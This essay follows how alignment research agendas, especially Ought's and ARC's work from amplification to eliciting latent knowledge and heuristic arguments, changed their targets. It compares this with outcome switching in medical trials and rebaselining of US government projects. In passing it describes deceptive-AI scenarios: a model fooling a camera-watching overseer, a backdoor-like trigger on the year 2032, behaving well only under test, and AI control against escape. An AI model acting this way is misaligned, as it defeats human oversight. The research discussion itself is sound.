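This is progress towards the automated researcher that Sutskever and Leike described, but on the part of the job where success is easiest to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks could show whether a fix had worked. They contrast these faults with problems such as scalable oversight, where a person has to judge the result and may not notice the automated researcher's mistakes. Aligning a superintelligent system would depend heavily on solving problems that need this kind of human judgment.

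## When is a successor still the same agenda? From amplification to heuristic arguments

OpenAI's superalignment plan depended on AI helping people judge work they could not judge alone. Paul Christiano had proposed a way to do this while at OpenAI, and later pursued related problems at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Between 2018 and 2026 this line of work changed its method four times. It began as a way to train models and is now a mathematical theory for predicting what neural networks will do. ARC presents its part of this history as one continuing agenda, though someone who read only the first and last papers might not guess they were related.

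### A person with many copies of a model

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for building up, in stages, the ability to judge tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, puts those to copies of the current model and combines the answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes this as Amp(M), a human answering a question with access to a model M. Developers then train M to imitate Amp(M), so that it gives the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can use the improved model to answer harder questions.

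Amplification was originally meant to provide a training signal for tasks that people can't evaluate. Christiano and colleagues showed that it could learn complex behaviour on algorithmic problems, which have clear rules for splitting them up. Most important questions have no such rules, and amplification would work on them only if people could answer them in small pieces, without anyone needing to see the whole.

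### Ought tries it on film reviews

Ought, a non-profit, set out to test this assumption, which it called factored cognition. Evans (2020) wrote on LessWrong, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, that the purpose was to learn whether amplification and related methods were viable. The experiments used only people, not machine learning.

In the main experiment, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, using smaller claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step.

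Under this rule, a sound argument with five steps passes only 59 per cent of the time if judges have an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each step right.

Ought (2020) analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges saw the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones, an accuracy of 69 per cent, but Ought chose the rule for combining their estimates afterwards, to fit the data. A different rule, which used the median estimate and a stricter threshold, gave an accuracy of only 55 per cent. Ought called the method "brittle in its current form".

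Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which a reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for that was spread across the review, so no short quotation could convey it. Judges also failed to notice when an argument left out something essential.

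Ought proposed remedies, including larger arguments and rebuttals in the expert's own words, but had not tried them. It hoped to show that accuracy improved as arguments gained layers, and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Improving accuracy with added layers was a good success criterion because anyone could check it, but the first experiment couldn't show whether two layers were better than one.

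### Was the turn to Elicit explained?

A reader, Wei Dai, commented on Evans's post to ask whether it was Ought's last update on the experiments. He thought the results were inconclusive and could not find the further experiments Ought had talked about. He wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods based on factored cognition. About two years later, the post still had no other comments.

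Ought had meanwhile turned to developing Elicit, an AI research assistant that later became a separate company, but it didn't drop factored cognition altogether. Its founders argued for supervising how an AI system reasons, not just its results, and released a software library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models. Ought may have made this shift because language models had become good enough to replace the human participants, and because a research assistant let it try the idea on real questions.

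That would make the change an evolution, but it wouldn't answer Wei Dai. Like Gavin in his 2023 map, Wei Dai looked for a full account and didn't find one. On this evidence, the change was quiet, at least about the test Ought had set itself, though neither search was exhaustive.

### Getting a model to report what it knows

In December 2021 ARC published its first technical report, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it considered "central to alignment". ELK means getting a model to report what it knows, even when people cannot check it.

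The standard example is an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI may know, but it could have learned to answer questions by predicting what a person watching the screen would believe. During training, such answers get the same ratings as honest ones when the people are right, and better ratings when they have been fooled.

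Amplification has the same weakness, because the person must rely on the model's answers to the smaller questions. The ELK report considers giving human judges AI help, much as amplification does, and looks for situations where even those judges would be fooled. It therefore addresses a difficulty in amplification, although it does not continue Ought's experiments.

The standard for success changed more than the problem did. Ought had measured how often its method was right. ARC rejects an algorithm if its researchers can think of any plausible way the algorithm could eventually fail, which lets them rule out many ideas on paper. ARC acknowledges that this may make it miss methods that would work on realistic models. A method could have passed a much better version of Ought's test and still failed ARC's.

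ARC offered prizes for solutions. About a year later, a forum curator was not aware that anyone had found a new proposal incredibly promising.

### Arguments that fall short of proof

ARC's next idea was to look for the reasons behind a model's behaviour. ARC described this as its "current approach to ELK" and as a follow-up to the report, so readers knew which problem the new work was meant to solve.

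A mathematical proof would be the most reliable kind of reason, but ARC thought proofs about large networks were infeasible, so it turned to heuristic arguments. These give a good estimate without certainty, and they can be improved by including facts they left out. Mathematicians use one to explain why there should be infinitely many twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If being prime were independent for n and n + 2, about 1 number in 191 would begin a pair. This estimate is a little too low because the two numbers are either both odd or both even. Allowing for that and for divisibility by other primes gives about 1 in 145.

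ARC's "no-coincidence principle" is the claim that every surprising mathematical fact has a heuristic explanation not much longer than the fact. A neural network is a mathematical object, so its behaviour should have one too. Software would find and use the explanation without people needing to understand it.

In the diamond example, developers would obtain an explanation of why the camera shows a diamond during training. If the camera later showed a diamond for a different reason, such as a picture in front of the lens, the system would raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

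The obstacle was that nobody had a formal language for heuristic arguments. ARC had started on one in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, but later set the general theory aside to focus on neural networks.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

By 2024 ARC had a second use for explanations. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but that input may become common after release. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it notices that the year is 2032. Researchers who understood the model's internal workings might be able to estimate the risk without seeing the failure. His team tried several methods on small language models with one to four layers.

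Jacob Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (October 2024) includes a diagram of how the parts of the research fit together. Heuristic explanations are at the bottom, and arrows lead up through rare-output estimation and anomaly detection to ELK and other alignment problems. The diagram is unusually useful to outsiders because it shows which older aim each new piece of work is supposed to serve.

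One commenter accepted most of the problems in the diagram but not the arrows from the bottom. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple computational rules. He argued that anyone can put a favourite idea at the root of a diagram without showing that the rest follows from it. ARC said this was probably the best critique of its agenda it had read since starting on heuristic explanations. It acknowledged that its reply did not fully rebut the central concern and that it had focused too much on one specific version of the theory.

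### A former employee's doubts

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he wrote that he had volunteered to write a public description of ARC's plans but put it off for more than a year because he never fully understood the leaders' thinking. He thought this was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its agenda.

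His greatest worry was about which facts need an explanation. GPT-2 writes "Obama" after "Barack" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains it further. ARC would have to accept some facts like this without explanation. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to", it would have learned nothing about whether the model was deceiving people. If it tried to explain everything, it might waste computing power on explanations the model hadn't learned, such as deriving gravity from the separate facts that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth.

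Matolcsi saw no good way to make the distinction. He had also noticed that his colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they could solve this one.

Explanations based on goals raised a similar difficulty. "The AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is competent" explains the picture on the screen equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the camera.

Matolcsi said that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20 per cent chance, which he thought was much too high. He wrote in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that either the research direction was fundamentally unsound or he still misunderstood some of the basics after more than a year. ARC supported him in writing the critique and announced it on its own blog.

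An ARC researcher replied that the best case for the agenda rested on an intermediate goal, which was to develop a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. The researcher thought such a theory would probably be useful for something, and said the plans for anomaly detection and rare outputs were "subject to revision". This would have narrowed the agenda considerably, since it is hard to show that a theory isn't useful for anything. Matolcsi answered that the problem of brute facts would come up anyway. After discussing it with others, the researcher agreed that Matolcsi was "basically right" about any realistic use in alignment.

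### A test that ARC could fail

Later in 2025, ARC adopted a more definite aim. In *Competing with sampling*, it admits that the earlier work had "no particular benchmark" for judging progress. The new benchmark was random sampling, the ordinary method of running a network on many inputs and averaging the results.

If researchers sample 1/ε² inputs, the expected squared error of their average is ε² times the variance of the network's output. With 10,000 inputs and an output that is always 0 or 1, the typical error is at most half a percentage point. ARC's "matching sampling principle" holds that an estimator can do at least as well in about the same time by using an explanation of the network's structure:

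average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the output

The explanation must be no longer than roughly the size of the network. ARC averages over randomly chosen questions, because an explanation written for one known question could simply contain the answer.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it can't rely on unchecked inputs resembling checked ones. Suppose that a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that researchers try, but their explanation of its structure suggests an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. ARC's estimator would count the 100 known outputs but use the explanation for all other inputs, giving an answer close to 0 if there are many possible inputs. This is useful if the network behaves well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse otherwise.

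The benefit could be very large for rare failures. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, finding it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply them.

ARC reported that its methods were competitive with sampling on some mathematical problems and on simple networks with random weights. It also reported progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer was trained. In 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on the results for random networks.

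### ARC's plan in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director. In *Returning to ARC* he described two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but he gives odds of under 50 per cent that finding explanations for neural networks is practical. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

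In the same year, someone who had returned to ARC posted a long answer to Matolcsi that described a substantial change in ARC's position. ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts as brute regularities, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. "We no longer believe that," the person wrote. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only about data from outside it. The person called the new answers "more falsifiable" and admitted that they make the agenda look much more ambitious. Matolcsi thanked the person but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond properly. ARC has declared this change, but in a comment under an old post, where few people will see it.

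*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which ARC published in 2026, gives a fuller account. In it, one of ARC's researchers, writing in a personal capacity, lists what the plan needs and how far each part has progressed.

| What the plan needs | Progress |
|---|---|
| Estimators that work from a network's structure | Often far better than sampling, including on simple random networks |
| A way to spot structure during training and pass it to the estimator | Not one non-trivial problem fully understood |
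| A way to handle real-world data | Little work so far, but the questions are now well defined |
| A definition of the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part |
| Anomaly detection (optional) | Mostly on the back burner |

The last row matters most for ELK. *ARC progress update*, the forum version of the 2025 post, relied on anomaly detection to deal with a model that could fool the system that checks it for catastrophes. In 2026 anomaly detection is optional, and the researcher doubts that anyone at ARC can explain how it would work. Without it, ARC might estimate very accurately how often the checking system would sound an alarm and still miss every catastrophe that fooled the system, as in the ELK example of the picture in front of the camera.

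ARC's home page still refers readers to the ELK report for its "broader research agenda". The report accurately describes ARC's ambition, but a visitor could easily assume that ARC is now working on the problem in the report's title, when most of its effort goes into an earlier step.

### A harder core, or a longer way round?

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether the older work survives. In one forum discussion, a researcher described ELK as a different approach to scalable oversight from Christiano's earlier one, but counted it as the same agenda. In another, someone asked which alignment ideas the field had more or less abandoned. One commenter answered "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised version of amplification in which a person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Another participant thought that amplification had not exactly been abandoned,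 but that nobody found such methods easy to get working.

These views are compatible because the first is about the aim of supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge, and the second is about one method for doing so, splitting the tasks into pieces.

ARC's defenders can point to a logical order in the changes. A person can't rely on a model's answers without knowing whether they are honest. Telling honest answers from deceptive ones may require knowing what produced them, and that requires a theory of explanation that works on neural networks. The plan also returns to its starting point. In 2018, Christiano and his colleagues were looking for a training signal, and he now wants to use explanations to predict how a model will behave and then to define a better loss function, the measure that a model learns to improve during training.

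But each step has moved further from anything a developer could use. Christiano and colleagues could run amplification on simple problems in 2018, and Ought could test amplification's main assumption with film reviews. ARC's clearest successes in 2026 concern random networks, which have learned nothing and so contain no hidden knowledge to find. The fictional lie-detection group would be in a similar position if it had set aside its probes to develop a theory of models that never lie. Christiano now presents ARC's approach as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he thinks there is a 20–30 per cent chance that they will.

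The first reading fits the work since 2021 better, because ARC has usually said which older problem each new step was meant to solve and has made its goals easier to test. It fits factored cognition poorly, because Ought's results neither refuted the idea nor strongly supported it, and ARC's later work bypassed the question.

A declared link between two steps also doesn't show that success at one will lead back to the other. ARC could begin to show this by beating sampling on fully trained networks, where there is structure to explain. Christiano expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. His colleague says it will be "a huge red flag" if ARC still has no good small examples of using a network's structure to make better estimates.

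## How often do targets move when the original is on record?

Alignment researchers rarely record their targets in a form that lets anyone count the changes. Medical researchers and US government agencies are often required to record theirs, and outsiders have compared the original targets with the later ones. Both groups often changed their targets, and medical researchers seldom mentioned the changes in their papers.

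### Why switching outcomes misleads

A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure, days in hospital and how well patients feel. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose one or a few of these as primary outcomes, the results they will mainly use to judge the drug. They record the choice in the protocol, the trial's detailed plan, and often in a public registry that dates each entry. A primary outcome serves the same purpose as an agenda's success criterion.

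Outcome switching means publishing different outcomes from the ones in the trial's plan. For example, if a drug fails to prevent deaths but patients leave hospital sooner, the paper might present days in hospital as the main result.

Every number in such a paper can be correct, and the paper can still mislead. Suppose that the drug does nothing and the researchers measure k outcomes, each with an independent chance p of looking good by luck. The chance that none looks good is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one does is

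1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.2 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. Researchers who are free to pick their main result afterwards can report success for a useless drug about two times in three. Outcomes in a real trial tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the figure. If all five always agreed, it would be 20 per cent.

The effect on a reader's conclusions can also be calculated. Suppose a drug that works has an 80 per cent chance of looking good on any one outcome, and a reader starts out thinking the drug is as likely to work as not. A good result on an outcome chosen in advance should raise the reader's confidence that the drug works to 80 per cent. If the researchers picked the best of five outcomes, the same result should raise it only to about 60 per cent, because a useless drug would usually have produced a good result too. A reader who doesn't know the researchers did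 this will still be 80 per cent confident.

### What the Danish files showed

Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, compared published papers with the files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. Of the 274 randomised trials the committees approved in 1994–1995, the team found published articles for only 102. The other 172 had never been started, finished or published.

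Of the 102 published trials, 82 defined a primary outcome in the protocol or the articles, and 51 of these (62 per cent) had a major discrepancy between the two. In 26 trials, the articles no longer treated a planned primary outcome as primary, and in 20 they omitted one. In 11, they introduced a primary outcome that was not in the protocol. If researchers had filed a formal amendment with the committee, Chan and colleagues counted the amended version as the plan, but only 2 trials had amended a primary outcome this way.

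The odds that researchers fully reported an outcome were 2.4 times as high if it was statistically significant. Among outcomes that measured harm, the odds were 4.7 times as high for significant results as for nonsignificant ones.

Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although their own protocols and articles showed that they had. The replies were less reliable than the documents, perhaps because some researchers had forgotten the details of trials that were years old, or didn't think a minor measurement counted.

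### Counting again with public registries

In 2005 an international committee of medical journal editors stopped considering papers on trials that had not been registered before they started. Registration let anyone make the comparison that had previously required access to Danish ethics files. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review of research up to December 2019, combined 70 articles that had checked the primary outcomes of 6,314 studies, nearly all of them medical. It estimated that 29–37 per cent of studies had at least one discrepancy.

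That range is for the average. Individual counts varied so much that a new one could be expected to fall anywhere from 10 to 68 per cent, and the reviewers could not explain the variation. They also wanted to count only undisclosed changes, but 57 of the 89 articles in the full review did not report how many studies had disclosed their changes, so the estimate includes both kinds.

Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, examined a random sample of 292 trials at German university medical centres. They compared each trial's registry entries from four points in time, then compared the latest entry with the paper. The primary outcome changed at some point in 161 trials (55 per cent), and only 2 of the 161 publications reported the change. Many of the changes were small, such as adding that family members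 would record a patient's seizures. But in 67 trials (23 per cent of the sample), the researchers had added or dropped a primary outcome, or swapped one with a secondary outcome.

In 41 trials, the latest registry entry matched the paper, and only an older version showed the change. Researchers can update an entry at any time, sometimes for good reasons. A research group can revise its web page in the same way, but a registry keeps the old versions.

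In the largest count, *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to compare the registry entry at the start of each of 27,227 drug trials with the final entry. The model detected changes to primary outcomes in 40.7 per cent of the trials. That total is less reliable than the sample size suggests, because most of the changes were modifications of an existing outcome, the kind the model was worst at identifying. Changes became less common over time but were more common in trials with industry funding.

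Switching seems to be at least as common where researchers have more freedom, as in cohort studies. These compare people who received a treatment with people who didn't, without assigning anyone to either group. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* examined 124 cohort studies that researchers had registered within a month of starting. The researchers switched outcomes in 60 of them and explained the switch in only 2. Among the studies where the direction of the switch could be judged, 77 per cent had switched in favour of a statistically significant result.

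Many researchers still don't leave a usable record. Cristea, Naudet and colleagues found in *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies* that only 69 of a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024 had been registered in advance. Of those, 24 had substantially changed a primary outcome.

### Fifty-eight letters to five journals

*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team based mainly in Oxford set out in late 2015 to count changes to trial outcomes and correct the published record. The team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that let researchers change their outcomes if they report the change and the reasons. The team therefore counted a declared switch as correct reporting.

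Even so, 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction. This 87 per cent can't be compared with the earlier figures, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to prompt a letter, and the average trial had 12 secondary outcomes. But 13 trials did not report a planned primary outcome anywhere. The papers also contained 365 new outcomes not identified as new, on average more than 5 per trial.

The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, listing the discrepancies without speculating about motives. The journals published 23:

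| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The journals that accepted criticism were not the ones that reported best. The *New England Journal* rejected every letter, but it had correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes, the best record of the five.

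The journal's editors told the team that any interested reader could compare a paper with the registry and the protocol. That comparison took the team one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* also said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with their printing so many unplanned ones.

The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that planned outcomes can turn out to be "suboptimal or wrong" and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They also considered registry entries less reliable than protocols. Goldacre and colleagues agreed that researchers may change a bad outcome, but pointed out that CONSORT requires them to report the change. They had used registry entries only when they could find no public protocol from before the trial, and none of the five *Annals* trials had one.

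The trials' researchers replied to most of the letters in *The Lancet*. According to Goldacre and colleagues, most of the replies showed further misunderstandings of correct reporting. This suggests many quiet switches came from people who did not know they were supposed to declare them. The journal's editors expressed no view, even when the team asked directly.

The team miscoded 2 of 756 discrepancies and acknowledged both errors. It also added two outcomes to its study after writing the protocol and disclosed the additions in one sentence.

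### Replacing a project's targets

Government projects have a similar problem. A project's baseline is its recorded targets for cost, schedule and performance, and managers "rebaseline" when they replace these with new ones. They may have good reasons, such as a new law that changes what a computer system has to do. They may also want to hide an overrun, because a project far over its original budget can appear to be on budget when measured against a revised one.

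For *Information Technology* (2008), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, surveyed the managers of 180 projects drawn at random from the 778 major computing projects that 24 agencies were funding that year. It estimated that agencies had rebaselined 48 per cent of major projects, and that 51 per cent of those had been rebaselined at least twice. The housing department had rebaselined one system seven times.

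The most common reasons agencies gave for the changes were a change in requirements, objectives or scope (55 per cent) and a change in funding (44 per cent). Agencies blamed overruns caused by the project's own performance in only 4 per cent of answers, and contractors in another 4 per cent. If these answers are accurate, most of the changes resemble evolution more than retreat. But the agencies were explaining their own decisions, and a manager who wanted to hide an overrun could truthfully cite a change in scope. GAO did not estimate how many of the changes were justified.

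Rebaselining could hide large cost increases and delays. The Coast Guard's Rescue 21 system was rebaselined four times. Its expected cost rose from $250 million to $711 million, and its completion date slipped from 2006 to 2011.

All 24 agencies had a rebaselining policy, but none of the policies fully met GAO's standards. Only 6 fully required managers to document a decision to rebaseline, including why the old plan no longer worked.

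### Making weapons programmes answer to the first estimate

Congress has dealt with this more strictly for weapons. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the Department of Defense must tell Congress when the cost per unit of a major weapon rises too far above its baseline. For years the law measured growth only against the current baseline, so, as GAO explained, a new baseline reset the measured cost growth to zero.

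In its defence act for the 2006 fiscal year, Congress added the original baseline as a second standard. A definition published by the Department of Defense gives the reason, which was to stop programmes from rebaselining shortly before they reached the 15 per cent limit. Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) lists the limits in force in June 2025:

| | Over the current baseline | Over the original baseline |
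|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a weapon's original unit cost is 100. The cost rises to 124, which the department adopts as the new baseline, and then rises again to 153. The first increase is 24 per cent and the second is 29 ÷ 124, or about 23 per cent. Both are significant breaches, but neither reaches the 25 per cent limit for a critical one. Against the original baseline, however, the cost has risen by 53 per cent, which is a critical breach.

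Smaller steps would hide even more. Three increases of 14 per cent, each followed by a new baseline, compound to 48 per cent without reaching a limit measured from the current baseline. After the third step, the total would be well over the limit if it were measured from the original baseline.

After a critical breach, the department must end the programme unless the Secretary of Defense certifies that it is essential to national security and meets several other conditions. The department must also find out what caused the increase. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), the department can revise the original baseline only after a critical breach. The department can therefore change even the original target, but only after Congress has been told that the programme missed it. ARIA's link from its new thesis to its old one similarly lets readers compare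 the two, though ARIA is not required to make the comparison itself.

A breach doesn't always mean a programme has gone wrong. The department once planned to buy 24,000 small bombs, then decided it needed only 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the unit cost defined by law also includes development costs, which the department now had to spread over fewer bombs, so that figure rose by 17 per cent and triggered a significant breach. Comparing a programme with its old target can show that something changed, but not why.

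### What does not carry over to exploratory research

These percentages come from trials with written protocols and projects with budgets, so they are not estimates for alignment research. Even among medical studies, the rates vary enormously. Alignment agendas also lack a common unit, so an outsider can't calculate how much smaller "find useful signals of deception" is than "detect any deception" in the way they can calculate that 153 is 53 per cent more than 100.

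The bigger difference is that a late-stage trial usually tests a treatment that already exists, whereas an alignment agenda often begins before anyone knows which question to ask. Early results are supposed to change the plan. When DeepMind's interpretability team found that simple probes beat its sparse autoencoders, keeping its old priorities for the sake of consistency would have wasted its time. Strict rules against changing targets could also lead researchers to choose vague ones that they can't miss. Vague targets are common even without such rules, since only 24 per cent of the registered cohort studies had fully specified their primary outcomes.

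The formula for lucky results applies only when researchers choose a target after seeing how they did on it. Suppose the fictional lie-detection group tries its probes on five kinds of lie, and the probes do well only on planned lies. It is sensible to make planned lies the new target, but this result is only weak evidence that the probes detect them, because one of the five scores might well have been good by chance. If the group then announces the new target and tests the probes on 1,000 new planned lies, it has only one chance to be lucky, so a good score would be real evidence.

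Success at detecting one kind of deception would not be evidence of an ability to detect any other kind. According to the 2023 review, disclosed discrepancies are little reason for concern, which makes sense when the worry is that readers will misjudge a drug. But if a group clearly announces that it has narrowed its target, a developer who was counting on it to detect every kind of deception still lacks that protection, though the developer now knows to look for another safeguard.

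## What does apparent continuity hide, and from whom?

When a group renames its work and never mentions the old target, a developer who was counting on that target may keep waiting for it. This also harms funders, newcomers, rival researchers, and people who reported their own failures honestly.

### The success rate

Suppose a field has started 20 research agendas, of which 5 reached their original aims and 15 failed. Six of the failures ended openly, while the other 9 continued under new names, so outsiders count them as still in progress. Someone who judges the field by its finished agendas sees 5 successes out of 11, or 45 per cent, when the true rate is 25 per cent.

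If s is the true success rate and h is the share of failures that outsiders count as ongoing, then

apparent rate = s / [s + (1 − s)(1 − h)].

Here s is 0.25 and h is 0.6, which gives 0.25 ÷ 0.55, or about 45 per cent. Outsiders know neither number, but they can put limits on s by including the 9 agendas they believe are ongoing. The success rate is 5 in 20 if all of these fail and 14 in 20 if they all succeed. A range of 25 to 70 per cent isn't much help, but 45 per cent is misleadingly precise.

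The distortion grows if a renamed agenda later reaches its easier aim. If 3 of the 9 do and outsiders record them as successes, outsiders will count 8 successes among 14 finished agendas, or 57 per cent, even though only 5 of the 20 have achieved their original aim.

Funders pay directly for hidden failures. If each agenda costs £1 million and a funder values a success at £3 million, an apparent success rate of 45 per cent suggests that £1 million buys about £1.36 million of value. At the true rate of 25 per cent, it buys only £750,000. Suppose that in a second field, also with 20 agendas, 6 succeeded and the researchers openly declared the other 14 failures. Its true success rate is higher, at 30 per cent, but looks much worse than the first field's apparent 45 per cent. A funder comparing the two would move money from the researchers who admitted their failures to those who didn't.

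### Seventy live agendas and two dead ones

The yearly reviews of alignment research are an obvious place to look for figures. In the 2023 review, Gavin complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning little stopped it from slipping back over ground it had already covered. He also wrote that the live agendas had changed completely in the five years since he joined the field. That much turnover should have left many dead agendas behind.

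*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers about 70 agendas and has only two entries under "known to be inactive". One is half of FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. The other is "Science of Evals", an effort to make the testing of AI models more rigorous. The lists don't provide enough evidence to conclude that dozens of the 70 are hidden failures.

The list of inactive work doesn't carry over every entry from year to year. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed MIRI's agent foundations work and the Alignment of Complex Systems Group's research on how language models interact, but the 2025 list includes neither. Being listed also doesn't mean that an idea failed. The 2024 entries included the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford institute rather than an agenda, and the Cambridge branch of a laboratory that the same review listed as active elsewhere.

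The reviewers also redraw their categories every year. According to *Methodology*, they split and merged many agendas in 2025, and they now group work less by well-known researchers and more by type of solution. This can hide one person's abandoned project within a broad entry that other people keep active. The reviewers sometimes rename agendas themselves, as in 2024, when they changed "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment" because they thought a field should have a name its members would accept.

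A team's change of course can add to the list of active agendas without adding to the list of abandoned ones. After DeepMind's team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, the 2025 review correctly had entries for both pragmatic interpretability and reverse engineering, which other groups were still pursuing. Many of the 70 agendas may also be too new to have failed, since the reviewers think the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year.

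Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these lists. One reader told the reviewers not to publish their review because its length would mislead people into thinking the field had made a lot of progress. They published it anyway, with a warning that "activity is not the same as progress".

### Why the work failed

The reason for a failure matters most to the next people who have the same idea. In 2023 Gavin listed four people and about $300,000 for the research on interactions between language models. A year later it was in the Graveyard, with no reason given. Anyone planning similar work would have to ask whether the questions had proved too hard, the money had run out or the researchers had found something better to do.

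A small group in the same map did better. It had set out to study the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that keep it aligned, and its listed output for 2023 was a postmortem. Declaring failure without a postmortem leaves much the same gap, as MIRI's declaration did because the research was unpublished.

Reasons also help people see when an old idea deserves another try. When OpenAI's o1 models began working through problems in written steps, the 2024 reviewers wondered whether this was "the revenge of factored cognition". Ought's experiments had found that short quotations can't convey evidence spread across a whole text. Researchers can check whether newer models still have that specific difficulty, which they couldn't do if they knew only that factored cognition "didn't work".

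### What the field once hoped to do

The DeepMind announcement made Richard Ngo, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, worry about people who would join the field later. He argued that many of the older researchers who had tried to understand intelligence at a fundamental level had since given up, but at least they knew what progress would have felt like. Newcomers might give up on that goal "before they even know what they've given up on". He added that pragmatic interpretability wasn't the main target of his criticism, because he thought other work was much further from solving the problem.

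The descriptions of interpretability that newcomers read changed between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 entry on ambitious interpretability defined it as the complete reconstruction of the algorithms a network has learned. The 2024 general entry on interpretability described most such agendas as seeking only models principled enough to root out problems such as deception, rather than a full reconstruction. The second entry covered a wider group of researchers, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone lowered their aim. But a student who started with the 2024 entry would have thought the smaller aim was the normal one.

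Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that something similar follows every scientific revolution. In his account, scientists rewrite their textbooks and keep mainly the earlier work that seems to lead to their current theory, so students see a steady accumulation of knowledge instead of a revolution. One of his examples is Newton, who credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a falling body's motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had found the pattern, but he rarely discussed forces and had not asked what force produced it.

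Kuhn accepted that textbooks, unlike histories, are meant to teach the current science quickly. Physics students can calculate correctly without knowing what Galileo meant, because Newton's theory does more than the one it replaced. But a smaller research aim may do less than the one it replaces. Someone who never learns that complete reverse-engineering was supposed to show that a model contained no deception may not notice that nothing has replaced it for that purpose.

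Other researchers objected that Ngo had overlooked a simple explanation: many people think modest measures can reduce the risk substantially. One argued that nearly all progress comes from such measures, so people who expect them to be enough should usually prefer them. Another didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought major reductions in risk were possible. The objection is a good answer to the charge that everyone has given up, but it addresses the worry about newcomers only if they hear about the larger aim before deciding against it.

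Readers of the 2024 review had a similar argument about "control", which means getting useful work out of AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. One reader thought researchers had turned to control because they were giving up on making AI share human values. Another saw it as a wider safety margin that would give people a chance to catch a model only just capable of escaping. It would also let them use stronger models for alignment research, and on this view the original aim is still in reach.

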